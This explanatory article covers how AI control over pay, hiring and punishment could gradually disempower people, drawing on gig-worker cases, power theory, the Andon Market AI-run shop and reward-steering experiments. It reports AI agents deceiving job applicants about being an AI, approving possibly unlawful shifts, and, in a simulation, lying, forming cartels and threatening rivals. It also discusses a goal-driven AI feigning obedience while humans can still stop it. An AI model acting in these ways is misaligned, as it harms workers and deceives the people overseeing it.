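# How AI control over rewards and punishments could gradually disempower humans

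## Rewards, punishments and power: the basic ideas

People work, follow rules and seek approval largely because of what they expect to gain or lose by it. Until recently, other people, such as employers, customers, officials and neighbours, decided nearly all of those gains and losses. Software now decides a growing share, and a small body of research covers what could happen to human authority if AI systems take over much of the rest.

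Susan, who has driven for several ride-hailing companies in Nairobi since 2016, already works under an early version of this arrangement. Her rating falls when she declines or cancels a trip, so she accepts trips to places where she doesn't feel safe. She told Human Rights Watch, for its May 2026 report *Algorithms of Exploitation*, that suspensions start at 24 hours, go to three days and then get longer, and that she fears a permanent block. She earns less than half as much per trip as when she started, and no company has told her why.

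Susan goes on the unsafe trip without being forced, because someone else controls what happens to her if she refuses. If AI systems came to have that kind of control over most workers, firms and officials, people could keep every legal right they have today and still lose most of their say over what happens. This might benefit the systems' owners, AI systems with goals of their own, or nobody in particular, and these are quite different problems.

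### Rewards, punishments and schedules

In neuroscience, a reward is anything an animal will perform an arbitrary action to get. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* explains that food does not count as a reward for a creature that simply moves up a chemical gradient towards it, because that response is fixed. Food becomes a reward once the creature will learn an unrelated act, such as pressing a lever, to obtain it. For people, rewards include money, ratings, praise and permission to go on working. Punishments are things an animal will act to escape or avoid. An incentive is a reward or punishment that a person expects and that depends on what they do, so a surprise gift is a reward but not an incentive.

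Withholding a reward can amount to a punishment when someone relies on that reward. A food courier in Delhi, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ravi, says that if he misses a ten-minute deadline, the company cuts his earnings, takes away his incentives and fines him. The fine is a punishment, while the lost incentive payment is officially just a bonus he failed to earn. But Ravi makes about $21.50 in an 18-hour shift, before paying for petrol and food, and someone in that position probably counts on the bonus.

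A reward schedule is a rule that sets which actions earn rewards and when. The idea goes back to B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which animals pressed levers or pecked keys for food. On a ratio schedule, as *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* explains, only the number of responses counts. On an interval schedule, time counts too, so food becomes available after, say, 60 seconds, and the first press after that earns it. Schedules can also produce behaviour they don't require. *Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour* describes how most animals on a fixed interval learn to pause after each reward and then respond faster and faster as the next one approaches, although no signal marks the time and a single well-timed press would be enough. Designs for managing people now use the same schedules. *BEP-IM*, a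 paper on incentives for drivers whose vehicles collect sensor data, draws on them because occasional rewards sustain a behaviour better than a reward every time.

### Five bases of power

Control over someone's rewards is one of several kinds of power. The social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven gave the standard classification in *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), which sorts power by why the influenced person complies.

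Reward power rests on a person's belief that someone else can give them what they want. It grows with the size of the reward and with how likely the person thinks they are to get it by complying. Piece-rate pay in a factory is a typical example. Coercive power rests on the expectation of punishment for not complying, as when a foreman can fire anyone whose output drops below a set level. Its strength depends on how bad the punishment is and how much complying reduces the chance of it.

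A punishment that comes whatever a person does gives them no reason to obey. *The Gig Trap* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) describes the case of Lucy M., who delivered for the Texan company Favor and lost her account in November 2020 because the company alleged she had not completed a delivery. She had completed it, and sent photographs and location data to prove it. Favor restored the account a week later, but by then she was behind on her rent. Mistakes like this hurt and frighten people, but on French and Raven's account they make the threat of punishment less effective as a means of control.

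The remaining three bases are legitimate power (the person accepts that the other has a right to give orders), referent power (the person identifies with the other or wants to be like them) and expert power (the person thinks the other knows better). A soldier may obey a legitimate order, and a patient may follow a doctor's advice, even when nobody is watching. Reward and coercive power depend much more on observation, since a controller can't reward or punish someone for actions the controller can't see. Even software that nobody would call intelligent can greatly extend what a controller sees. Human Rights Watch found from DoorDash's own disclosures that the American delivery company records its couriers' routes, when they collect and drop off each order, every offer they decline and every link they click in the app. No human supervisor could have watched a courier that closely, and a company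 can reward or penalise anything it can observe.

French and Raven also warned that whether withholding a reward is a punishment depends on how the person denied it sees it. That seems right in the case of Ravi's bonus.

### A model of steering by reward

The basic mechanism fits in one line. A person chooses among actions. Write v(a) for how much they value action a on their own account, all things considered, and r(a) for what the controller adds to it: positive for a reward, negative for a punishment. The person picks whichever action makes

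v(a) + r(a)

largest.

A driver is choosing between a short trip near home, worth 10 to her, and a long trip across the city, worth 6. If the company doesn't intervene, she takes the short trip, but the company would like her to take the long one. Here is what happens under six schemes.

| Scheme | Short trip | Long trip | She picks | She ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10 | 6 | short | 10 |
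| Bonus of 3 for the long trip | 10 | 9 | short | 10 |
| Bonus of 5 for the long trip | 10 | 11 | long | 11 |
| Bonus of 5 for either trip | 15 | 11 | short | 15 |
| Penalty of 5 for the short trip | 5 | 6 | long | 6 |
| Penalty of 5 for either trip | 5 | 1 | short | 5 |

Her own preference gap is 10 − 6 = 4. The company changes her choice only when

r(long) − r(short) > v(short) − v(long) = 4.

A bonus of 3 is smaller than the gap, so it doesn't change her choice, but a bonus of 5 does. At exactly 4 she is indifferent. Paying her 5 whichever trip she takes makes her better off by 5 but doesn't change her choice, because the difference in r is still zero. Computer scientists who design rewards for learning programs call this policy invariance. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes early work on which changes to a reward function leave the best behaviour unchanged.

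The bonus for the long trip and the penalty on the short trip both lead the driver to take the long trip, so someone who saw only where the car went couldn't tell them apart. But the driver gains 1 under the bonus and loses 4 under the penalty. The company also has to pay the bonus every time it works, whereas it never has to carry out a threat that works, because she complies.

An equal r leaves choice alone only if it is equal across everything the person could do, including walking away. Suppose the driver could quit for a job worth 12. With no bonus she quits, since 12 is more than 10. With 5 added to both trips she stays, since 15 is more than 12. So a payment that doesn't favour either trip can still keep her in the job. How strongly it does so depends on what she could get elsewhere, an idea central to the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory of dependence. Money can also change v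 itself. A driver with a comfortable unconditional income may stop caring much about the next fare.

The form of a reward schedule matters as well as the sum, as one DoorDash worker's case shows. Mae D. of Portland, Oregon, joined in May 2021 for a $600 bonus, payable once she had completed 250 deliveries in two months. One delivery was a 60-mile round trip that paid $10. At that year's official US mileage rate of $0.56 a mile, the drive cost her $33.60, so v was about −$23.60 before counting her time. (The rate covers insurance and depreciation, so her cash loss that day was smaller.) Spread evenly, the bonus would have added $2.40 to each delivery, far too little to make the trip worth taking. Because the bonus was all or nothing, however, accepting made sense if refusing trips like that one lowered her chance of the $600 by more than about four percentage points. She told Human Rights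 Watch that she knew she would miss the bonus if she was picky. The researchers calculated from her records of 308 orders that, after mileage, she earned $14.04 an hour with the bonus, just above Portland's $14 minimum wage, and $8.50 without it.

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to chains of decisions, where each choice determines which choices come next. A "principal" with a limited budget attaches bonuses to certain steps, and an "agent" then picks the path with the highest total of its own rewards plus bonuses. The motivating example is a navigation app such as Waze, whose owner may want drivers to explore little-used roads or pass an advertiser's shop. In one worked case, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. A bonus of 1 moves the agent to a path worth 7 + 1 = 8 to the agent and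 3.5 to the principal. A third path is worth 5 to the principal but only 6 to the agent, so moving the agent there would take a bonus of 2, and the principal's budget is only 1.

The agent in this example finishes with 8, the same as it would have had without the bonus. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove more generally that, in decision problems shaped like a tree, a bonus no larger than necessary leaves the agent's total unchanged. The principal gets the whole benefit of the steering. To set such a bonus, she has to know the agent's preferences precisely. For a human agent, that means knowing the smallest sum that will change their mind. A controller who has to guess at these preferences will sometimes overpay, and the person keeps the difference. A controller who can better predict what people will settle for can therefore pay them less, even if their choices stay the same.

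### Fate control and behaviour control

The American social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley drew a closely related distinction in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959). Fate control is the ability to affect what another person gets regardless of what that person does. Behaviour control is the ability to change your own behaviour in a way that makes it worthwhile for another person to change theirs. Parents have nearly complete fate control over a newborn, but it would be pointless for them to try to steer the baby's behaviour with it. A person who switches to a different café has some behaviour control over friends who want to sit with her.

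*Conditions Affecting Attempts to Convert Fate Control to Behavior Control* (Callahan, 1973) uses a small table to show how fate control can turn into behaviour control. One person, P, can give another, O, either 5 or 0, whatever O does. O has two options and no reason of her own to prefer either. P then adopts a rule of giving 5 whenever O takes the first option and 0 whenever she takes the second. P has no more to give than before, but O now has a reason to take the first option. To make this work, P has to keep watching O and matching the reward to what she did.

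In the model, bare fate control is the power to raise or lower r on all actions together, and conversion means making r depend on the action. Conversion has a limit. If P can move O's outcome by at most 5, P can overturn any preference weaker than 5 but none stronger. A landlord who can only adjust the rent a little may get tenants to put the bins out on the right day, while one who can evict them has the power to get much more, even if neither landlord has asked for anything yet.

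People who hold fate control convert it into control over behavior less than one might expect. Callahan had 80 students supervise a worker, actually a confederate of the experimenter, who was addressing envelopes. The students had up to $1.50 to hand out after each work period. Male supervisors did use pay to push for higher output, chiefly when they had wide discretion over it and their own earnings depended on the worker's performance. The effect was modest, and only marginal among women. Two earlier studies had found little sign of conversion, and in one of them the supervisors cared more about paying fairly than about changing how anyone worked. Callahan's study is a master's thesis that used a simple task and small sums, so it is weak evidence. It does suggest that a sense of fairness restrains people who control other people's pay. A program that adjusts pay to meet a delivery target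 has no such restraint unless someone writes one in.

Conversion doesn't require a plan, either. Callahan recounts experiments that Kelley, Thibaut and two colleagues ran in 1962, in which two participants each controlled the other's reward but neither knew how the rewards worked. Over repeated rounds, the pairs tended to settle into choices that rewarded them both, each having shaped the other's behaviour without knowing it.

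### Who holds the power on paper, and who uses it

The person with the right to hand out a reward may not be the one who determines where it goes. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who has found out picks the project she prefers. A boss who hasn't does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind pick could turn out very badly and because what suits the subordinate usually does her some good too. So the subordinate has real authority in a share of cases equal to

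(1 − E) × e,

although the boss could overrule every one of them.

In May 2025, for example, Amazon wrote to Human Rights Watch that it does not use automated technology to terminate drivers on Amazon Flex, its app for freelance delivery drivers, and that a human is always involved. That human has formal authority, but how much real authority they have depends on how often software makes a recommendation and how often the reviewer can look into a case properly, and Amazon's statement gives neither number. As an illustration, if software makes a recommendation in every case (e = 1) and the reviewer has time to look properly into one in ten (E = 0.1), the recommendation settles 90 per cent of cases. If the reviewer could look into half of them, it would settle 50 per cent.

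Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, who look after their own careers and comfort. Software may have no such interests, but the model works the same way whether a recommendation departs from the boss's wishes because of self-interest, a badly chosen target or a mistake. In Aghion and Tirole's account, heavy workloads and urgent decisions both shift real authority to subordinates. Each approval is reasonable given what the boss knows at the time, and she never agrees to give up control.

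### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without anyone seizing power at a particular moment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), a version of which appeared later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They call people "disempowered" when those people cannot command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. They contrast this gradual loss with the more familiar scenario of an AI system that outwits its makers and suddenly takes over. They base their case on the claim that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work and cooperation.

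Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. Wages might fall towards nothing as a share of the economy while people live comfortably on investments or a basic income. Elections might continue while officials rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues give a present-day cultural comparison in which many Indigenous peoples in North America have more means of making and sharing their art than before, but remain marginal in the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. For instance, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until necessities become unaffordable, even as the economy grows fast.

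People can be disempowered without an AI system ending up in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose that ability through disruption alone, with nothing else gaining it. The paper also summarises a finer division by the philosopher Adam Bales into domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the main part in settling humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised while still living comfortably and getting what they want.

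Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two degrees to detect, because the usual measures of prosperity could all be rising. Suppose an AI-run administration pays everyone a generous unconditional income. In the model, this is an equal r on every action, which leaves people's choices much the same. But the administration also has fate control over the entire population, and it could make the payment conditional just by changing the rule.

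## When it is the AI that controls the reward

Changing the rule behind a payment is only one of the jobs involved in running it. Someone also has to find out what people did, decide individual cases, send the money and deal with mistakes. A government or company can hand some of these jobs to software and keep the rest, so the statement that an AI controls a reward could mean several quite different things. Control over a reward has five functions:

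1. setting the criterion, which means choosing what earns the reward or punishment
2. measuring conduct, or finding out what a person did
3. deciding, or applying the criterion to that person
4. delivering, which takes control over the money, job or permission at stake
5. reversing, which means being able to block or undo the decision

Each function can have one holder on paper and another in practice, as in Aghion and Tirole's account of formal and real authority.

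A speed camera performs only one of the five functions by itself, which is measuring the car's speed. Legislators and road authorities set the limit. A fixed threshold settles most cases, sometimes with an official checking the photograph. The authority then sends the fine, and a court can cancel it. The camera still matters a great deal, because drivers have much less reason to obey a limit that nobody enforces.

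With a credit score, software also helps set the criterion. A lender chooses the outcome to predict, usually failure to repay, and a statistical model uses data on past borrowers to identify which facts predict it. The model, rather than a person, determines how many points an applicant loses for opening several new accounts. Credit bureaus supply the measurements, and the lender sets a cut-off and provides the money. A borrower can get a false entry corrected but has little hope of getting the model's weights changed, so the power to reverse a decision is much more useful against errors of measurement than against a bad criterion.

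An AI system is an instrument when it measures or delivers and people do the rest. It is a delegate when it also decides cases, but people set the rules and can reverse its decisions. It is an independent controller when it sets the criteria, holds the resources, and cannot be overruled in practice. A speed camera is an instrument, and so is a credit score that a loan officer weighs alongside other evidence. A lender's software becomes a delegate once it rejects applicants without a person first reviewing the case.

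In real systems, control can be split between an AI and a human. An AI agent might write every rule in a workplace while the owner keeps the bank account, in which case the agent has power only until the owner cancels its payment card. So who can deliver and reverse rewards and punishments is usually a better guide to who is ultimately in charge than who writes the rules.

### An AI agent runs a shop

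Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, signed a three-year lease on the premises. It gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to set up a profitable shop there, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop opened on 1 April 2026.

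Luna has no body, so it runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post under Luna's name from the shop's second week, describes things Luna did without anyone's approval, such as ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, making deals to sell local art, and changing employees' schedules. When a tool broke or Luna was unsure about strategy, it went to "the Board", its name for the humans in charge. The post's answer to whether Luna could fire people was "technically yes", though not lightly.

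People did more to set up and run the shop than Andon Labs' launch post suggests. The post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, says the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them", but NBC News found that the company's initial instructions to the agent included hiring an employee to run the shop from day to day. People at Andon Labs also opened Luna's bank and email accounts, capped its spending at about $100,000 and continued to approve significant purchases.

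Luna ran the recruitment itself. It wrote the job adverts, posted them on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and negotiated pay. Some applicants got an offer after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, on the grounds that they had no retail experience. With some applicants, Luna disclosed that it was an AI only when they asked. The Next Web quotes its explanation that putting this in the advert would confuse candidates and probably put good ones off.

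Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs these people, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. At the launch, the company added "For now" to its statement that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### The dismissal

Six days before it hired anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. The handbook said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and that continued lateness could lead to dismissal. One of the people Luna hired was late for 17 of 23 shifts. With only six punctual shifts, this employee must have been late for the third time by the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days, a simple program would have issued the warning by then.

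Luna had lost track of the handbook. The fullest account is from the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarises a report by The Decoder. Luna formally recorded six of the employee's late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. The employee once arrived 68 minutes late when due to open the shop alone, and had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

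Eventually the staff of Andon Labs stepped in and told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit", as The Star reported in *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the handbook and proposed a milder step than dismissal, which TechFeed describes as a verbal caution and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* as a formal warning. Luna went through the whole record only after a staff member pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. It then recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. It also advised that a person should break the news in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

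On 14 August, the company announced that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. In the same post, it admitted that "we had to remind her to act". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human manager would have fired the person much sooner.

It's hard to say who made the decision. Without the staff's two interventions, the employee would probably have stayed, and the question about fit was a fairly strong hint. But the staff didn't ask for a dismissal outright, and Luna could have stuck to its milder proposal. Comparing Luna with other models given the same case helps a little in judging who was responsible.

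### Seven models judge the same employee

Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven AI models. Four of them recommended dismissal every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs did not explain why. The company concluded that the most capable models would have reached Luna's verdict and that weaker ones would have hesitated more. It also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, after someone on X predicted that it wouldn't fire anyone. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

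The ranking of individual models means little, because each was run only three times. A model that would recommend dismissal four times out of five has about an even chance of doing so in all three runs (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one that would recommend it a third of the time would never do so in about 30 per cent of such tests. The spread across models, from always recommending dismissal to never recommending it, is more informative. It suggests that the facts of the case didn't settle the answer, so an employee's job could depend on which model the employer used.

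That model can change without the employee noticing. The Next Web names the model behind Luna as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star reports that it was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December the screen on the shop's counter read "Claude Fable 5.2". Customers and staff have dealt with "Luna" throughout.

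The models were far less careful about hiring than about firing. Luna had to find a replacement, and one applicant had several warning signs, including a string of short jobs. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person and counted the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of what the last employee had done, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and then recommended hiring again. The models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant didn't get the job, but only because Andon Labs required at least one successful reference check.

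Here the reminder changed what most of the models planned to do but had much less effect on what they finally recommended. A firm rule from the humans, which the agent could not waive, determined the final recommendations.

### Which functions Luna held

How much control the AI has depends on the reward. Luna had nearly full control over small things such as shifts, but much less over whether someone kept their job.

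| Function | Shifts and leave | Hiring | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the criterion | Luna | Luna, until Andon Labs required a reference | Luna, in its handbook |
| Measuring conduct | Luna | Luna, by phone interview and trial shift | Luna, with large gaps that staff filled |
| Deciding | Luna | Luna at first, later subject to the reference rule | Luna recommended after prompts, and staff approved |
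| Delivering | Luna | Luna made the offers, and Andon Labs is the employer | Andon Labs |
| Reversing | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

Wages more or less belong in the last column. Luna, the AI agent, negotiated them, but Andon Labs guarantees them, so Luna can't cut off anyone's income by itself.

Luna is a delegate, though unusually it wrote many of its own rules. Its owner, Andon Labs, set the goal of making a profit, holds the lease and the employment contracts, and can overrule it. It is less clear how often the owner would do so. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the company has said that its managers intervene only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Under that policy, a harsh or foolish decision would stand if it were legal. In practice, staff intervened a good deal more than that, including over a forgotten handbook, which was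 neither illegal nor unethical. Luna also once approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California labour law, for which Andon Labs would have been liable as the employer.

An AI can also hold a function without using it to steer anyone. By an earlier Andon Labs count, Luna and Mona (the agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm) had between them approved all 26 requests for leave and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The Next Web reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months before the dismissal, so the two accounts may cover different periods. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, an agent that approves every request has fate control over people's leave but hasn't converted it into behaviour control. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires after the dismissal called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and the boss "a damn near non-entity",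 and was more worried about the shop losing money.

### Will AI managers stay this lenient?

Earlier agents were even easier to manipulate. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's vending-machine agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One customer got an agent to include scores for "trust" and "business" in every message, and the agent then seemed to prioritize those scores far above making money. In effect, the customer had set the agent's criterion and was rewarding it with points. Claudius, an agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom in a joint project with Andon Labs, sold tungsten cubes at a loss after staff persuaded it to. The agents and the people they dealt with could therefore each use rewards to influence the other, and the people were often better at it.

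This weakness probably has a lot to do with training, which means it can disappear. Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made more money in it than any other model Andon Labs had tested, and that scammers couldn't trick it into handing money over. The model also lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had done worse than the older Opus 4.6. Andon Labs thinks this is because Anthropic left out some training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and that this training had made Opus 4.6 both more profitable and less honest.

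If The Star is right about the model, Luna was running on Opus 4.8 when it didn't record eleven late arrivals. The leniency at Andon Market may therefore reflect that model's training more than how AI managers behave in general. A simulation with no real employees is a limited guide to how Opus 5 would treat a real employee who arrived late, but Petersson sees the same risk. According to The Next Web, he doesn't think the experiment showed an AI boss to be more ruthless than a human one. However, The Star reports that he has also warned that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless and follow goals. If such models can fire people, he said, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in".

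### Agents that hire strangers

A company pays Luna's staff their wages whatever the agent does. The arrangement is looser on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, where AI agents can hire people and pay them for particular tasks. If an agent there chooses the task, checks the result and releases the money, it holds four of the five functions for that payment, and perhaps the fifth if the worker has nobody to complain to.

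The number of people who sign up for a marketplace like this is a poor measure of how much reward power the agents on it have, because signing up takes a few minutes and commits nobody to anything. Better measures are how many tasks agents post, how many they pay for, and how many people come to count on the income. Suppose that 1,000 people register and agents pay for ten tasks a week at $50 each. The average registered person earns 50 cents a week, which is too little to change how people live. But having a hundred people available for every task does give agents an advantage on price, and an agent offering $50 could probably get the job done for $20.

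Even if agents do pay people for work, it would remain unclear how often a human is directing the agent. For example, a task might pay someone $30 to hold up a sign outside a conference. A marketing manager may have thought of the sign and told an agent to find someone to hold it, in which case the agent is an instrument. Or the manager may have given the agent $500 and told it to get the company noticed, and the agent came up with the sign, which makes it a delegate with a lot of discretion. The agent would be an independent controller only if it chose its own projects and had money that no human could take back. A person could also be posing as an agent because being hired by an AI makes a better story.

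In all four cases, the worker sees the same listing, does the same task and gets the same $30. To tell the cases apart, an observer would need to know who funded the account, what instructions the agent had, and who could have stopped the payment. A count of completed tasks includes none of this information, so even a busy marketplace would not by itself be evidence that AI systems had started hiring people for their own purposes.

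### Three possible holders of the power

When an AI hands out rewards, the power could lie with humans acting through it, with an institution that nobody controls, or with an AI that has its own goals. The five functions describe what the system does, but identifying who holds the power also requires asking whose purposes the criteria serve and who could change them.

Andon Market is mostly a case of humans acting through an AI. Andon Labs wanted to learn how agents behave as managers, and its results were widely reported even though the shop has yet to make a profit. The danger in this arrangement is that an owner or official could use control over other people's income for private ends. That danger is old, but AI makes such abuse easier because the owner no longer needs human managers, who might object, leak or go easy on a colleague.

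An institution that nobody steers is harder to picture, but the shop has briefly been one a few times. In June two visitors from the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess tried to buy some mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, receiving contradictory instructions and payment links that didn't work, and the mugs arrived broken. Nobody wanted this to happen. On a larger scale, one company's software might set pay according to ratings that another company's software produces, under targets that a departed executive chose years ago. People would win and lose jobs under rules that served no one's current wishes, and each human involved could truthfully say that they hadn't made the decision. Many executives expect to move in this direction.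 In a survey of 469 chief executives and other senior business leaders by the research firm Gartner, cited by the blogger Goryachev, 27 per cent expected their organisations to run mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028. Forecasts like this are often wrong, and a company could run without much intervention while its owners still watched it closely.

An AI with goals of its own would use rewards to get something no human had asked for. The Vending-Bench results don't quite show this, because humans gave Claude Opus 5 the goal of making money, and it used cartels and threats to pursue that goal. But nobody told it to use them, and a model that learns harmful methods during training might also learn goals its makers never intended. To steer people for long, such an AI would need resources that humans couldn't easily take away. Luna is far from having these, since Andon Labs can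 take back its card and shop at any time.

A worker may be unable to tell which of the three they are dealing with. In the model from the previous section, a person's choice depends only on the size of the reward or punishment, not on who controls it or what they want. A $5 bonus for the late shift has the same effect on the worker's choice whether a greedy owner, an old spreadsheet or a scheming AI sets it.

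A worker could ask who controls the AI, but the agent's own account may not help much. Applicants at Andon Market didn't always learn that they were talking to an AI, let alone who had instructed it. In an April post, Luna denied that there was "a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain", yet four months later the staff had to prompt it twice before it recommended the dismissal. The screen on the counter shows the model's name, but an employee can't learn from that who can overrule it.

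A worker can learn more about whether anyone is in charge by watching what happens when a rule goes wrong. If a bonus scheme starts losing money or drives away good staff, an attentive owner will change it, while an institution that nobody is running will keep it. The worker may have to put up with a bad rule for months before learning anything, though, and the test works least well on an AI with its own goals. While humans can still take its money away, such an AI has strong reason to respond to complaints and corrections exactly as an obedient one would.

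## Experiments in steering people's choices through rewards

In the model of the driver and her two trips, adding the same bonus to both doesn't change which one she takes. But that driver knows what each trip pays. If she had to find out by trying them, a controller could get her to prefer one by choosing when each reward was available, even if the total reward on both trips was the same.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed in a simple game that a program can steer people's choices by controlling when they are rewarded. A person picks one of two squares on a screen, 100 times. After each pick, a smiley face means they have won a cent and a sad face means they haven't. Before each pick, a program decides whether each square will pay, and over the whole game it has to put exactly 25 rewards on each. The program's goal is to get the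 person to pick one particular square, the target, as often as possible. The 157 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, picked the target 70 per cent of the time on average, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

### How the program learned to steer

A program that learns by trial and error has to play far more games than researchers could arrange with real people. So Dezfouli and colleagues first built an artificial player by fitting a small neural network to records of 484 people who had played the game without such an adversary. On each turn, the network takes in the last choice and its result, updates an internal summary of the game so far, and gives the probability that the person will pick each square next. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

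The researchers then froze this network and trained a second program, which they call the adversary, against it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that lead to a higher score. On each turn the adversary reads the artificial player's internal summary and decides which squares will give a reward. It scores a point whenever the artificial player picks the target. A reward given now can affect choices many turns later, so the adversary must learn how to spread its 50 rewards over the game.

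In the final step, real people made the choices. The artificial player only followed each person's clicks, so that the adversary always had an estimate of what that person would do next. The adversary did somewhat worse against people than against the artificial player, which had picked the target 76.4 per cent of the time.

Simulated games illustrate the adversary's tactics. In one, the adversary rewarded choices of the target steadily at first. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards without driving the player away, and used up the other square's rewards while the player was choosing the target. When the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Another player had a habit of trying the other square, finding nothing and going straight back, so the adversary put a reward on that square just after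 the player had left it.

### Why some rewards go unseen

In a standard model of learning, called Q-learning, a person keeps an estimate, Q, of how well each option pays. After trying an option, they move its estimate part of the way towards the result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a reward and 0 for no reward, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much each result changes the estimate. The estimate for the other option doesn't change, because the game never shows whether that option would have given a reward.

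Let α be 0.5 and both estimates start at 0.5. The player tries the left square, which is the target, and wins, so Q(left) rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. She tries the right square and gets nothing, so Q(right) falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25. Suppose that with this gap she picks left 80 per cent of the time. The controller now puts a reward on the right square. If she picks left, as she probably will, Q(right) stays at 0.25 and the controller has got rid of one of its 25 rewards without her knowing. If she picks right and finds the reward, Q(right) rises to 0.625 and she has much more reason to go back.

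On average, she receives one of every five rewards the controller places on the right at moments like this. She would have received two or three if the controller had placed them when she was equally likely to pick either square.

This works only because her behaviour varies from turn to turn. If she had the same 20 per cent chance of trying the right square on every turn, her tries would on average win equally often on both squares, however the controller arranged the rewards. The controller has to know when she is least likely to try the right square, so it needs a good model of how she learns. Dezfouli and colleagues checked this by swapping their adversaries. An adversary trained against Q-learning programs got those programs to pick the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but got the artificial player fitted to people to pick it only 58.1 per cent of the time. The adversary trained for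 people got the Q-learning programs to pick the target only 55.2 per cent of the time.

So people don't learn exactly as the formula predicts. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by searching for equations that fit people's choices better. But rewards would go unseen under any formula in which people learn nothing about the option they passed up.

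### Mistakes and trust

The second task in the 2020 study steered people through the order of events, not through rewards. People saw 350 shapes one after another and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90 per cent, and hold back for the rare kind. An adversary kept the number of rare shapes the same but moved more of them towards the end, when people had been more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who got this arrangement made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference was small, but this adversary got no information about how the person was responding.

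In the third task, the adversary was itself a player. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and chose how many to give the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary then chose how much of it to return, from none to all. One version, trained to make as much money as it could, repaid generously at first to win the investor's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random.

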